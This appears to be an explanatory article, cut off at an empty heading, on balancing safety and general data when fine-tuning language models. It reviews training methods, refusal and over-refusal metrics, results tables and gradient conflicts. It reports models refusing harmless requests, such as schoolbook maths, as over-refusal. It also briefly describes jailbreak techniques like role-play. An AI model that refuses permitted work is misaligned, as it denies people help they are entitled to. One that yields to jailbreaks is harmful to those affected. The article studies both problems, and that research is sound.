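# The cost of finding the right mix of safety and general data when fine-tuning language models for safety

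## How safety fine-tuning works and why general data is mixed in

Safety fine-tuning is additional training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or answer risky ones with care. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text (pretraining), then trains it to follow instructions, and adds safety fine-tuning during or after that second stage. The training data consists of example requests, each paired with the response the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar responses more likely.

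Most developers mix ordinary requests with helpful answers into the safety data, because a model trained only on refusals tends to get worse at other tasks. They then have to decide how much of each kind of data to use.

Safety data pairs harmful or risky requests with safe replies. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, made theirs from 2,000 hostile questions in a public Anthropic dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction and then write a safe reply, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide to doing so. General-purpose data covers everything else people ask for, such as a school algebra problem with its worked solution. Some requests fall between the two because they are harmless but look harmful. When Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested "Where can I buy a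 can of coke?" for *XSTest*, Meta's Llama 2 chat model replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given response. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and a reference response $y$, SFT lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

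where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to each token after the ones before it. The loss falls as the reference response becomes more probable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses pairs. Each prompt comes with a preferred response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$; for a harmful request these might be a refusal and a compliant answer. A frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as the point of comparison. For any response $y$, let

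$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

which is positive if training has made that response more likely than it was at the start. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly count for more, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

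A separate choice is which weights may move. In full-parameter fine-tuning, all of them may. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

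Either loss can be used with either choice of weights. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried all four combinations in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. The combination matters here because a mix of safety and general data that suits one may not suit another.

### Forgetting, and the usual remedy

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new. All of a model's abilities share the same weights, and training changes those weights to lower the loss on the current examples. If none of the examples involves algebra, a change that ruins the model's algebra doesn't raise the loss.

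*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found forgetting in several models trained on a series of instruction tasks, and it was more severe in the larger models. Mou and colleagues treat the damage from safety training as the same phenomenon.

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing some of the old training data into the new set so that damage to old abilities raises the loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it, both in base models and in models that already followed instructions. Some forgetting is unavoidable because a model has limited capacity.

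Strict replay requires the model's original training data, which most developers working on someone else's model do not have. The *Jupiter-N* team had it because their starting model, Nemotron 3 Super, came with public post-training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining part of that data with replay text that the model itself had generated. More often, developers use a public instruction dataset instead. Mou and colleagues used OpenOrca, a large collection of answers by GPT-4, when they retrained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. How well a substitute dataset protects an ability presumably depends on whether it contains similar tasks, so the choice of general data matters as well as the quantity.

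General data also keeps the model answering harmless requests. If every reply in the training set is a refusal, the training loss does not discourage the model from refusing everything. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to what they call lexical overfitting: the model reacts to a word such as "kill" whether the target is a person or a Python process. Ordinary general data, such as algebra problems, only partly corrects this because it seldom contains alarming words. Some developers therefore also train on borderline requests, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,200 safety examples with 1,200 borderline ones and found that neither half alone gave the best results.

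### What developers measure

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. Many of the test requests are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get past the model's training. Mou and colleagues passed every response to Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe", and counted the unsafe ones. The rate depends a lot on the test. Before they trained it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.3% on one jailbreak benchmark, 10.8% on a second and 24.6% on a third, all with the same judge. It is therefore hard to compare rates from different papers, but a change on a fixed test is informative.

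Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *XSTest* has 250 harmless prompts, plus 200 harmful ones so that a model cannot score well by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, partial refusal (objecting first, then helping) and full refusal. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

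Sorting responses by hand is slow. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is faster but misses subtler refusals, so in *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify the responses. They also gave credit for partial compliance that avoids harmful content. For Microsoft's Phi-4 models, this credit alone changed the score by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points.

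General ability is really a bundle of tests. Mou and colleagues used these:

- MMLU, 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, scored by whether the reply starts with the right letter
- MATH, competition problems, scored by matching the final answer
- HumanEval, 164 programming tasks, scored by running the code
- MT-Bench, 80 multi-turn conversations, in which GPT-4o rates each reply from 1 to 10

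A drop in these scores can reflect over-refusal as well as lost ability. After full-parameter SFT on safety data alone, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54.5 to 9.3 on MMLU, where guessing among four options would earn about 25. A model that had only lost knowledge should not score below chance, so it must often have failed to reply with a letter. Refusal is the likely reason, because Mou and colleagues found frequent refusals of harmless instructions when they read the outputs of models trained this way.

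Model judges make all this testing practical, but they also make errors. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label responses as harmful and checked its labels against human ones. *FalseReject* did a similar check on its judge and found close agreement. Bianchi and colleagues found that a harmfulness scorer trained only on hostile questions could not recognize helpfulness and often scored it as harm.

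Some papers combine the measures into one score. Li and colleagues define "recall" as 100% minus the average unsafe rate and "precision" as 100% minus the average over-refusal rate (a statistician would call this specificity), then take their harmonic mean as an F1 score. On one Llama 3.1 model, these were 95.62 and 72.27, which gave an F1 of 82.32. A single number makes it easy to rank training sets, but it also fixes the relative weight of harmful answers and needless refusals, and the developers of a medical assistant and a children's tutor are unlikely to want the same weighting.

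### The safety share

Papers describe their mixes as counts, percentages or ratios, sometimes with the general data first. These can all be converted to a safety share, which is the number of safety examples divided by the total number of examples in the mix. A mix of three parts general data to one part safety data has a safety share of 25%, not 33%.

| Mix | Safety examples | General examples | Safety share |
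|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, SFT comparison | 4,000 | 12,000 | 25% |
| Aakanksha and colleagues, "15% safety" | 5,457 | 30,000 | 15.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *FalseReject*, "90:10" | 1,300 | 12,000 | 9.8% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, largest mix | 2,000 | 20,000 | 9.1% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, smallest mix | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The 1,300 "safety" examples in *FalseReject* are prompts that appear harmful but are benign, with replies that help with the safe reading and warn about the unsafe one. Its ten per cent safety share is therefore not directly comparable to a mix with ten per cent refusals.

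The last two rows show a difficulty that affects most experiments on proportion. The share of safety data cannot change unless the amount of safety data or general data also changes. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to a fixed set of 20,000 general ones. This raised the safety share from 0.5% to 9.1%, but it also increased the amount of safety data twentyfold, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. In a separate test, Mou and colleagues kept 4,000 safety examples and increased the general examples from 4,000 to 20,000. This lowered the safety share from 50% to 16.7%, but it also tripled the size of the training set. Holding the total fixed would avoid the change in size, but each added safety example would then replace a general one.

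Counting examples also ignores their length. A one-line refusal has far fewer tokens than a page of worked mathematics, so refusals that make up 25% of the examples may make up a much smaller share of the text.

### Two different tasks

Developers mix safety data with other data for two purposes, one of which is to make an existing model safer. In that case, training on safety data can weaken the model's general abilities, so developers add general data as replay to help the model retain them.

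The other is to keep a safe model safe while training it for something else, such as a company's own classification task. Now the refusals are the old behaviour at risk, and the safety data serves as replay. The danger is real even when the new data is innocent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks and measured the change in attack success rate:

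$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{after}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}$$

A positive value means the model has become less safe. Each task was run at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The higher rate reduced safety much more than the lower one in all three models on most tasks. It also generally gave better accuracy on the task, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will tend to choose the less safe setting.

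Bianchi et al. and *FalseReject* both started with pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The models had to learn this from the general data, so a mix that works for them may be a poor guide for a finished chat model.

### The claim

Mou and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that current approaches to safety training require "computationally expensive searches for the optimal proportion" of safety and general-purpose data, and yield limited gains. Such a search involves training a version of the model on each candidate proportion, testing every version, and keeping the best. They add that developers alternate between red-teaming, or attacking their own model to find weaknesses, and retraining on what they found, and that each round requires a new balance.

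That sentence makes several claims, and some could be true without the others. The proportion might matter a great deal but carry over from one model to the next, in which case a developer would search once and reuse the answer. Or each model might need its own search, but with runs so small that the search takes little compute. Mou and colleagues propose LoRA training on safety data alone as a way to avoid the search, so these claims also motivate their method.

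Calling a mix "optimal" also requires a rule for comparing results. In their comparison, the best result is the one with the most safety under a "tolerable" loss of performance. They assessed over-refusal only by reading outputs and gave no rate for it. A developer who would tolerate less loss in mathematics, or who counts needless refusals, could choose a different mix from the same runs.

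## What happens as the proportion changes

As the share of safety data rises, a model refuses more harmful requests. It also refuses more harmless ones and, in many experiments, gets worse at other tasks. The share at which these problems appear varies widely, and most of the experiments measured only two of the three outcomes.

### A few hundred examples, or too many

In 2023, a small share of safety data seemed enough to make a model safer with little loss of general ability. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general examples plus varying numbers of safety examples. The model's answers became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the data. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Even with 2,000 safety examples, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell only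 from 77.16% to 77.09%.

The drawback of more safety data was excessive caution on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues tested each model on 50 of these questions from an early version of *XSTest*. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples, 9.1% of its training data, was too cautious on more than half of them. The researchers suspected that their training data contained too few prompts of this kind. They did not test more than 2,000 safety examples, but they were certain that adding more would at some point damage general ability as well.

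Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the recipe on newer models with 1,000 safety examples and 20,000 general ones. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A safety share of 4.8%, which had seemed about right in 2023, already caused noticeable over-refusal. *DataRx* (2026) also reports that better safety generally came with more over-refusal in three models trained with varying safety shares.

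### Safety against general ability

Mou and colleagues ran the most direct test of proportion. They took 4,000 harmful requests with safe replies by GPT-4 from the training portion of SafeEdit, which covers 15 of the dataset's 48 kinds of jailbreak. They added 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 or 20,000 general examples from OpenOrca, so the safety share fell from 50% to 16.7%. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mix with full-parameter SFT. Overall, more general data reduced both the loss of ability and the gain in safety.

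Every mix contained the same number of safety examples, so the extra general examples must have weakened safety by counteracting the refusals.

Their main comparison, between safety data alone and a mix of 25% safety data and 75% general data (12,000 examples), shows the size of the effect. For DPO, each general example was a pair of answers, one more helpful than the other. The first three columns give attack success rates in per cent, where lower is safer. In the other four, higher is better.

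| Model | Full-parameter training | WildJailbreak | SG-Bench | SALAD-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None (starting model) | 40.05 | 36.63 | 34.46 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| | SFT, safety only | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| | SFT, mix | 16.25 | 2.26 | 2.06 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| | DPO, safety only | 15.95 | 1.40 | 2.74 | 7.64 | 69.98 | 66.4 | 80.55 |
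| | DPO, mix | 29.95 | 10.46 | 11.74 | 7.66 | 70.50 | 69.2 | 82.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (starting model) | 18.30 | 10.82 | 24.62 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| | SFT, safety only | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| | SFT, mix | 15.30 | 3.17 | 3.22 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| | DPO, safety only | 6.45 | 0.76 | 3.98 | 7.37 | 11.83 | 45.8 | 67.40 |
| | DPO, mix | 21.15 | 5.79 | 22.86 | 7.45 | 54.98 | 47.4 | 64.51 |
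| Mistral 7B | None (starting model) | 56.70 | 60.55 | 43.14 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| | SFT, safety only | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| | SFT, mix | 29.35 | 5.21 | 3.72 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.85 |
| | DPO, safety only | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.04 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 21.70 |
| | DPO, mix | 37.20 | 5.84 | 8.96 | 6.19 | 53.04 | 11.4 | 38.65 |

With SFT, safety data alone cut Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 18.30% to 0.05%, but its MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 9.34. With a mix of safety and general data, MMLU was 63.41, above its starting score, but the attack success rate was 15.30%, so most of the safety gain on this test was lost.

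The same mix does much better on the other two safety tests. On SALAD-Bench, Llama went from 24.62% to 3.22%. One possible reason is that WildJailbreak's attacks, which derive from real chatbot conversations, are less like the training data than SG-Bench's six well-known techniques, such as making the model start its reply with a set phrase. If that is right, general data weakens refusals of unfamiliar attacks first, and developers can't train on those in advance.

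SFT on safety data alone lowered Qwen's MATH score by 10.8 points. Mixing in general data from OpenOrca recovered only one of those points, while the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.05% to 16.25%. Judging by these two results alone, a developer had little reason to add OpenOrca. Mou and colleagues also found that the mix changed the model's weights much more than safety data alone did. This suggests that general data trains the model towards the answers in that dataset rather than simply holding it near its starting point, and OpenOrca's worked mathematics may be no better than Qwen's own.

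DPO mostly preserved more ability than SFT but gave less protection, except on Mistral, where DPO on safety data alone severely damaged the model. After DPO on the mix, WildJailbreak attacks on Llama succeeded 21.15% of the time, up from 18.30% before any safety training.

### Lost knowledge or refusal?

Llama's MMLU score of 9.34 is below chance, which suggests refusal more than lost knowledge. Llama would get this score by answering about 37% of the questions if it had lost all its knowledge and was guessing, or about 17% if it had kept all its knowledge. On these assumptions, roughly 63% to 83% of its replies did not start with an option letter.

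The other scores fit this reading. After SFT on safety data alone, Llama's HumanEval score fell only slightly, from 68.63 to 66.28. After DPO on safety data alone, Llama scored 11.83 on MMLU but exactly its original 45.8 on MATH. Refusal explains this pattern more easily than forgetting, since a model would be unlikely to forget that much history and law and keep all of its competition mathematics. Some replies may also have been marked wrong only because they gave the right answer without starting with its letter.

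Training a model on refusals can make it refuse harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version that rarely refuses, on refusals and about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The model refused none of the school word problems in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, before this training and 95.75% of them afterwards. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". If they had measured only accuracy, the model would have appeared to have lost nearly all its ability to do arithmetic.

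However, safety training can damage more than a model's willingness to answer. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested MMLU by making the model choose among the options, so it could not refuse. Llama 3.1 8B's score still fell from 59.38 to 46.28 after safety training. The training differed from Mou and colleagues' (it used LoRA on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests), so the 13-point drop is not an estimate of the loss in their model.

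Qwen2.5 7B gave a different result in the same experiment. Its MMLU score hardly changed, from 68.63 to 67.81, but its score on GSM8K, which requires a written solution, dropped from 91.00 to 24.20. The model still had the knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions, but it may have refused to write solutions or begun answering without working through the problems.

HumanEval scores can also fall. Mistral's score dropped from 40.24 to 21.70 after DPO on safety data alone, and the larger Qwen2.5 14B lost almost ten points after SFT. Llama's drop on MMLU most likely came mainly from refusals and partly from lost knowledge. Counting its refusals on MMLU would be an easy way to settle this.

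### Safety against over-refusal

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) measures the trade-off that Mou and colleagues left out. Manacá-1B is a small Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion weights. Its developers used LoRA to train it to refuse, on a mix of refusals of harmful requests, helpful answers to harmless requests (some of them sensitive), and general data.

The researchers found the problem by accident when, for the second version of the safety training, they raised the number of refusals to 1,539 but left the general data at 200 examples. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Using 1,700 general examples in the third version cut over-refusal to 23.5%, but the model refused 14 of the 16 harmful test requests instead of all 16.

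The model still refused requests from people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. For the fourth version, the developers nearly doubled the helpful examples, from 145 to 280, by repeating good answers to requests like these. Over-refusal halved again, to 11.8%, and the model refused 15 of the 16 harmful requests. The share of general data had hardly changed, so the improvement came from the kind of harmless examples used, not the proportion.

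Menezes and colleagues then trained six models on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples, varying the amount of general data to isolate the effect of the proportion. The safety share in this table counts only the refusals.

| General share | Safety share | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 68% | 100% | between 14.7% and 32.4% |
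| 30% | 59% | 100% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 51% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 42% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 34% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Raising the share of general data to 30% of the mix cuts over-refusal by more than half with no measured loss of safety. Above 30%, the model begins to answer an occasional harmful request. Over-refusal keeps falling until the share reaches 50%, then rises again at 60%.

The evidence for the bend is weak, because the rise at 60% amounts to two more refusals among 34 harmless prompts. Menezes and colleagues call it exploratory, although it appeared in both the plain and the sensitive prompts. If the bend is real, the 280 helpful examples may partly explain it. They taught the model most directly to answer sensitive requests, and they made up 14% of the smallest mix but only 6% of the largest. However, the share of refusal examples fell at the same rate, so this can't fully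 explain the bend.

The scan covered safety and over-refusal. Menezes and colleagues tested general ability on the fourth version, whose mix was 48.3% general data. Its average on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench was about the same as before safety training (2.67 against 2.54), but its score on following exact formatting instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%.

Manacá refused 5.9% of harmless prompts when safety data made up 42% of its fine-tuning mix, while the LLaMA model that Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned was overcautious on more than half of its harmless test prompts at a safety share of 9.1%. The tests and models differ, but a gap that large means the safety share alone predicts very little about how overcautious a model will be.

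### Why the goals conflict

Part of the explanation lies in the shared weights. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on safety data, $g_u$ the gradient of the loss on general data, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a standard approximation for what one small step on safety data does to the general loss:

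$$\Delta L_u \approx -\eta\,\langle g_u, g_s\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_u, g_s\rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. It is negative when they oppose each other, and learning to refuse then makes the model worse at general tasks.

The same approximation shows what a mix does. With a safety share $s$, an average step follows $s\,g_s + (1-s)\,g_u$. Let $c = -\langle g_u, g_s\rangle$, which is positive when the gradients conflict. The two losses then change by

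$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\,\big[s\,\lVert g_s\rVert^2 - (1-s)\,c\big]$$

$$\Delta L_u \approx -\eta\,\big[(1-s)\,\lVert g_u\rVert^2 - s\,c\big]$$

In each bracket, the first term is progress from the model's own training examples for that goal and the second is damage from the other kind. More general data shrinks the progress on safety and increases the damage to it, which is the pattern Mou and colleagues observed. Both losses fall only if

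$$\frac{c}{c+\lVert g_s\rVert^2} < s < \frac{\lVert g_u\rVert^2}{\lVert g_u\rVert^2+c}$$

Suppose the safety gradient has length 3, the general gradient has length 1, and $c$ is 0.6. Any safety share between about 6% and 62% then lowers both losses. As the model learns the refusals, the safety gradient shrinks. If its length falls to 0.5 and the angle between the gradients stays the same, $c$ becomes 0.1 and the range becomes about 29% to 91%. A fixed share of 20% would therefore lower both losses early in the run but let the safety loss rise again later. This calculation is only an approximation for small steps, and a low loss on the training refusals doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse a new jailbreak.

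Several groups have measured such conflicts. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for the user's task and for safety opposed each other in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) reports that Llama 2's loss on harmful answers fell as it trained on Alpaca. In many layers, the direction that made the model more useful had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the direction that made it more harmful (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). General data can therefore weaken refusals without containing anything harmful, because it trains the model to do what the user asks, and this can carry over to harmful requests.

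Cai and colleagues found that the conflict was concentrated in certain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. They scored each head by how strongly its two gradients opposed each other and how much general tasks depended on it. When they trained only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores, Llama averaged 61.34 on general tasks. It averaged 56.02 when they trained the quarter with the highest scores, and 36.78 when they trained all the heads. Safety was similar in all three cases.

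Sun and colleagues tested the idea by removing the part of each safety step that overlapped with gradients from general tasks. With this correction, Qwen2.5 7B remained strongly safe after SFT followed by DPO and scored 63.96% on an instruction-following test, compared with 51.94% without it.

Opposing gradients are only part of the cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which harmless fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals. Reducing gradient conflict during training lessened the damage but did not prevent it. Ordinary drift in the weights was enough to disrupt refusals substantially.

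Over-refusal arises because harmful requests are made mostly of harmless words. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse this request can also teach it to associate refusal with "create a video" and "can you help me". Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing a filing cabinet legally and securely. They then trained the uncensored Llama 3 with the loss

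$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The weight $\alpha$ does a similar job to the safety share, by changing how much each kind of example counts instead of how many there are. Before training, the model refused 3.63% of the cleaned-up requests. With $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the harmless data, it refused all of them. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it still refused 71.37%, but only 45.38% once GPT-4o had rewritten the requests to be much less like the originals. The closer a harmless request was to the training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

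Lu and colleagues traced the same effect to gradients. When a model trains on refusing prompt $x$, its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K(x', x)$, calculated from the gradients of the two prompts:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Standard SFT was not teaching the model to tell harmful prompts, such as "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?", from harmless look-alikes, such as "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" The similarity between the two groups was high and stayed roughly constant throughout training, so the refusal rates for both rose together.

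Changing the proportion of general data therefore moves a model along the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Improving the trade-off takes examples that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, as the crisis examples did for Manacá. Xue and colleagues got a similar result by replacing the 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 based on the cleaned-up requests. Refusals on GSM8K fell from 95.75% to 0.99%, but the model complied with 7.95% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1.36%.

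### Choosing a point on the curve

A search can rule out any mix that is worse than another on one measure and no better on the rest. In the Manacá scan, the mixes with 10% and 20% general data were no safer than the one with 30% and caused more refusals of harmless requests. The 60% mix was as safe as the 40% mix but also caused more of these refusals. The remaining mixes, 30%, 40% and 50%, form a Pareto frontier, a set of results in which no measure can improve without another getting worse.

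The choice among those three depends on how bad a developer considers each kind of error. Menezes and colleagues recommended 40% because it had the highest harmonic mean of the safety rate and the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse, which weights the two rates equally. A developer who could not accept any harmful answers in the test would choose 30%, and one who cared mainly about avoiding needless refusals would choose 50%.

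The rates on a test also don't measure how often people make each kind of request. Suppose a service receives 10 harmful requests and 500 sensitive but harmless ones in a day, and the Manacá rates apply to it. Moving from 30% to 50% general data would then produce 1.25 more harmful answers a day and 44 fewer wrongful refusals, or about 35 fewer refusals for each extra harmful answer. The move is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is less than about 35 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true of a rude joke, but it plainly isn't true of instructions that could help someone kill a stranger, who has no say in the matter.

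Lost ability is a third quantity to weigh. Cai and colleagues measure it as the points of general ability lost for each point of safety gained. When all the attention heads were trained, Llama lost about 1.25 points per point of safety, and Qwen lost about 0.86. A developer can use these ratios to find the way to reach a given level of safety with the least loss of ability, but they don't determine what level to aim for. Someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals and how much lost mathematical ability are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer, and they can't settle that by training more versions of the model.

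## Why the best proportion does not carry over

A developer who has decided how to weigh harmful answers against needless refusals still can't copy the proportion of safety data from someone else's model. The right proportion depends on the safety data, the general data, the model's size and earlier training, and the task. Developers also keep adding safety data as they find new attacks, which changes a mix they have already balanced.

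### The choice of general data

Mou and colleagues mixed the same 4,050 safety examples with each of three general datasets and trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mix with full-parameter SFT. The datasets were OpenOrca; LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen questions and answers; and UltraChat, a large set of machine-written conversations. LIMA improved safety the most but also reduced general ability the most. OpenOrca reduced general ability the least but improved safety less than LIMA did.

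The LIMA result may have little to do with LIMA's content. Mou and colleagues used all 1,030 LIMA examples but 10,000 from each of the other general datasets, so safety data made up 80% of the mix with LIMA and 29% with the others. A higher share of safety data tends to make a model safer but less capable, whatever the general data. The researchers kept LIMA at its full size because its creators had built it to show that quality and variety matter more than quantity. Training on 1,030 OpenOrca examples would have separated the effect of LIMA's content from the effect of the safety share, but the smallest OpenOrca set they tried had 4,000.

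OpenOrca and UltraChat make a fairer comparison. At the same 29% share, OpenOrca preserved more ability, so a developer who had found an acceptable share with OpenOrca would have to search again after switching to UltraChat. But the shares match only by number of examples. Because each UltraChat example is a whole conversation, the proportion of safety text probably differed.

### The quality of the safety data

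A poor safety dataset can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 per task. They drew these examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, either at random or by various selection rules. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

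| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
| Aegis, random | 7.50 | 13.77 | 37.77 |
| Aegis, longest replies | 53.74 | 57.25 | 83.11 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.31 | 4.64 | 29.96 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23 | 50.08 | 88.31 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.70 | 12.29 | 62.43 |

Random examples from Aegis made all three models safer, but random examples from BeaverTails made them more dangerous. The choice of examples within a dataset mattered just as much. Llama 3's attack success rate ranged from 4.31% to 53.74% depending on which 1% of Aegis was used.

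Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples. One supposedly safe reply in their candidate data answers a question about slipping an insect into someone's food by explaining how to get a friend to try eating bugs. Removing the replies labeled "unsafe" doesn't solve the problem. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) removed them before training Llama 3 with a 10% share of BeaverTails. The model answered 31.60% of harmful test requests unsafely, compared with 6.28% without added safety data.

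When the safety data is poor, the best share of it may be zero. Zhang and colleagues mixed BeaverTails with GSM8K and found that raising the share of BeaverTails made the models less safe. A little Aegis data cut attack success sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the models overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the selected examples.

The DataRx method chooses examples by looking for refusals that the model has not yet learned. It first records the model's internal state at each layer $l$ for 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 harmful answers, and averages each group to get $r_l$ and $c_l$. For a request $x$ and reply $y$ that produce the state $h_l$, the refusal score is the average over $L$ layers of the difference between two cosine similarities:

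$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[\cos(h_l, r_l) - \cos(h_l, c_l)\big]$$

DataRx then ranks each candidate example by

$$R(x, y_{\text{dataset}}) - R(x, y_{\text{model}})$$

This is high when the dataset's reply is a clear refusal and the model's own reply is not. Part of DataRx's benefit comes simply from considering only refusals of harmful requests. A rival method that also keeps only such refusals, and samples them evenly across kinds of harm, brought Llama 3 down to 27.89% on BeaverTails. It achieved more than two thirds of DataRx's improvement over random selection.

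The share of safety data that works well for one model may be wrong for another because models differ in which harmful requests they already refuse. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues divided harmful Aegis requests into those the target model refused and those it answered, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the answered requests made all three models safer than training on the refused ones. The same safety dataset therefore contains more useful examples for some models than for others, and a 1% share of it can help much more if the model still answers many of its requests.

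### Model size and earlier training

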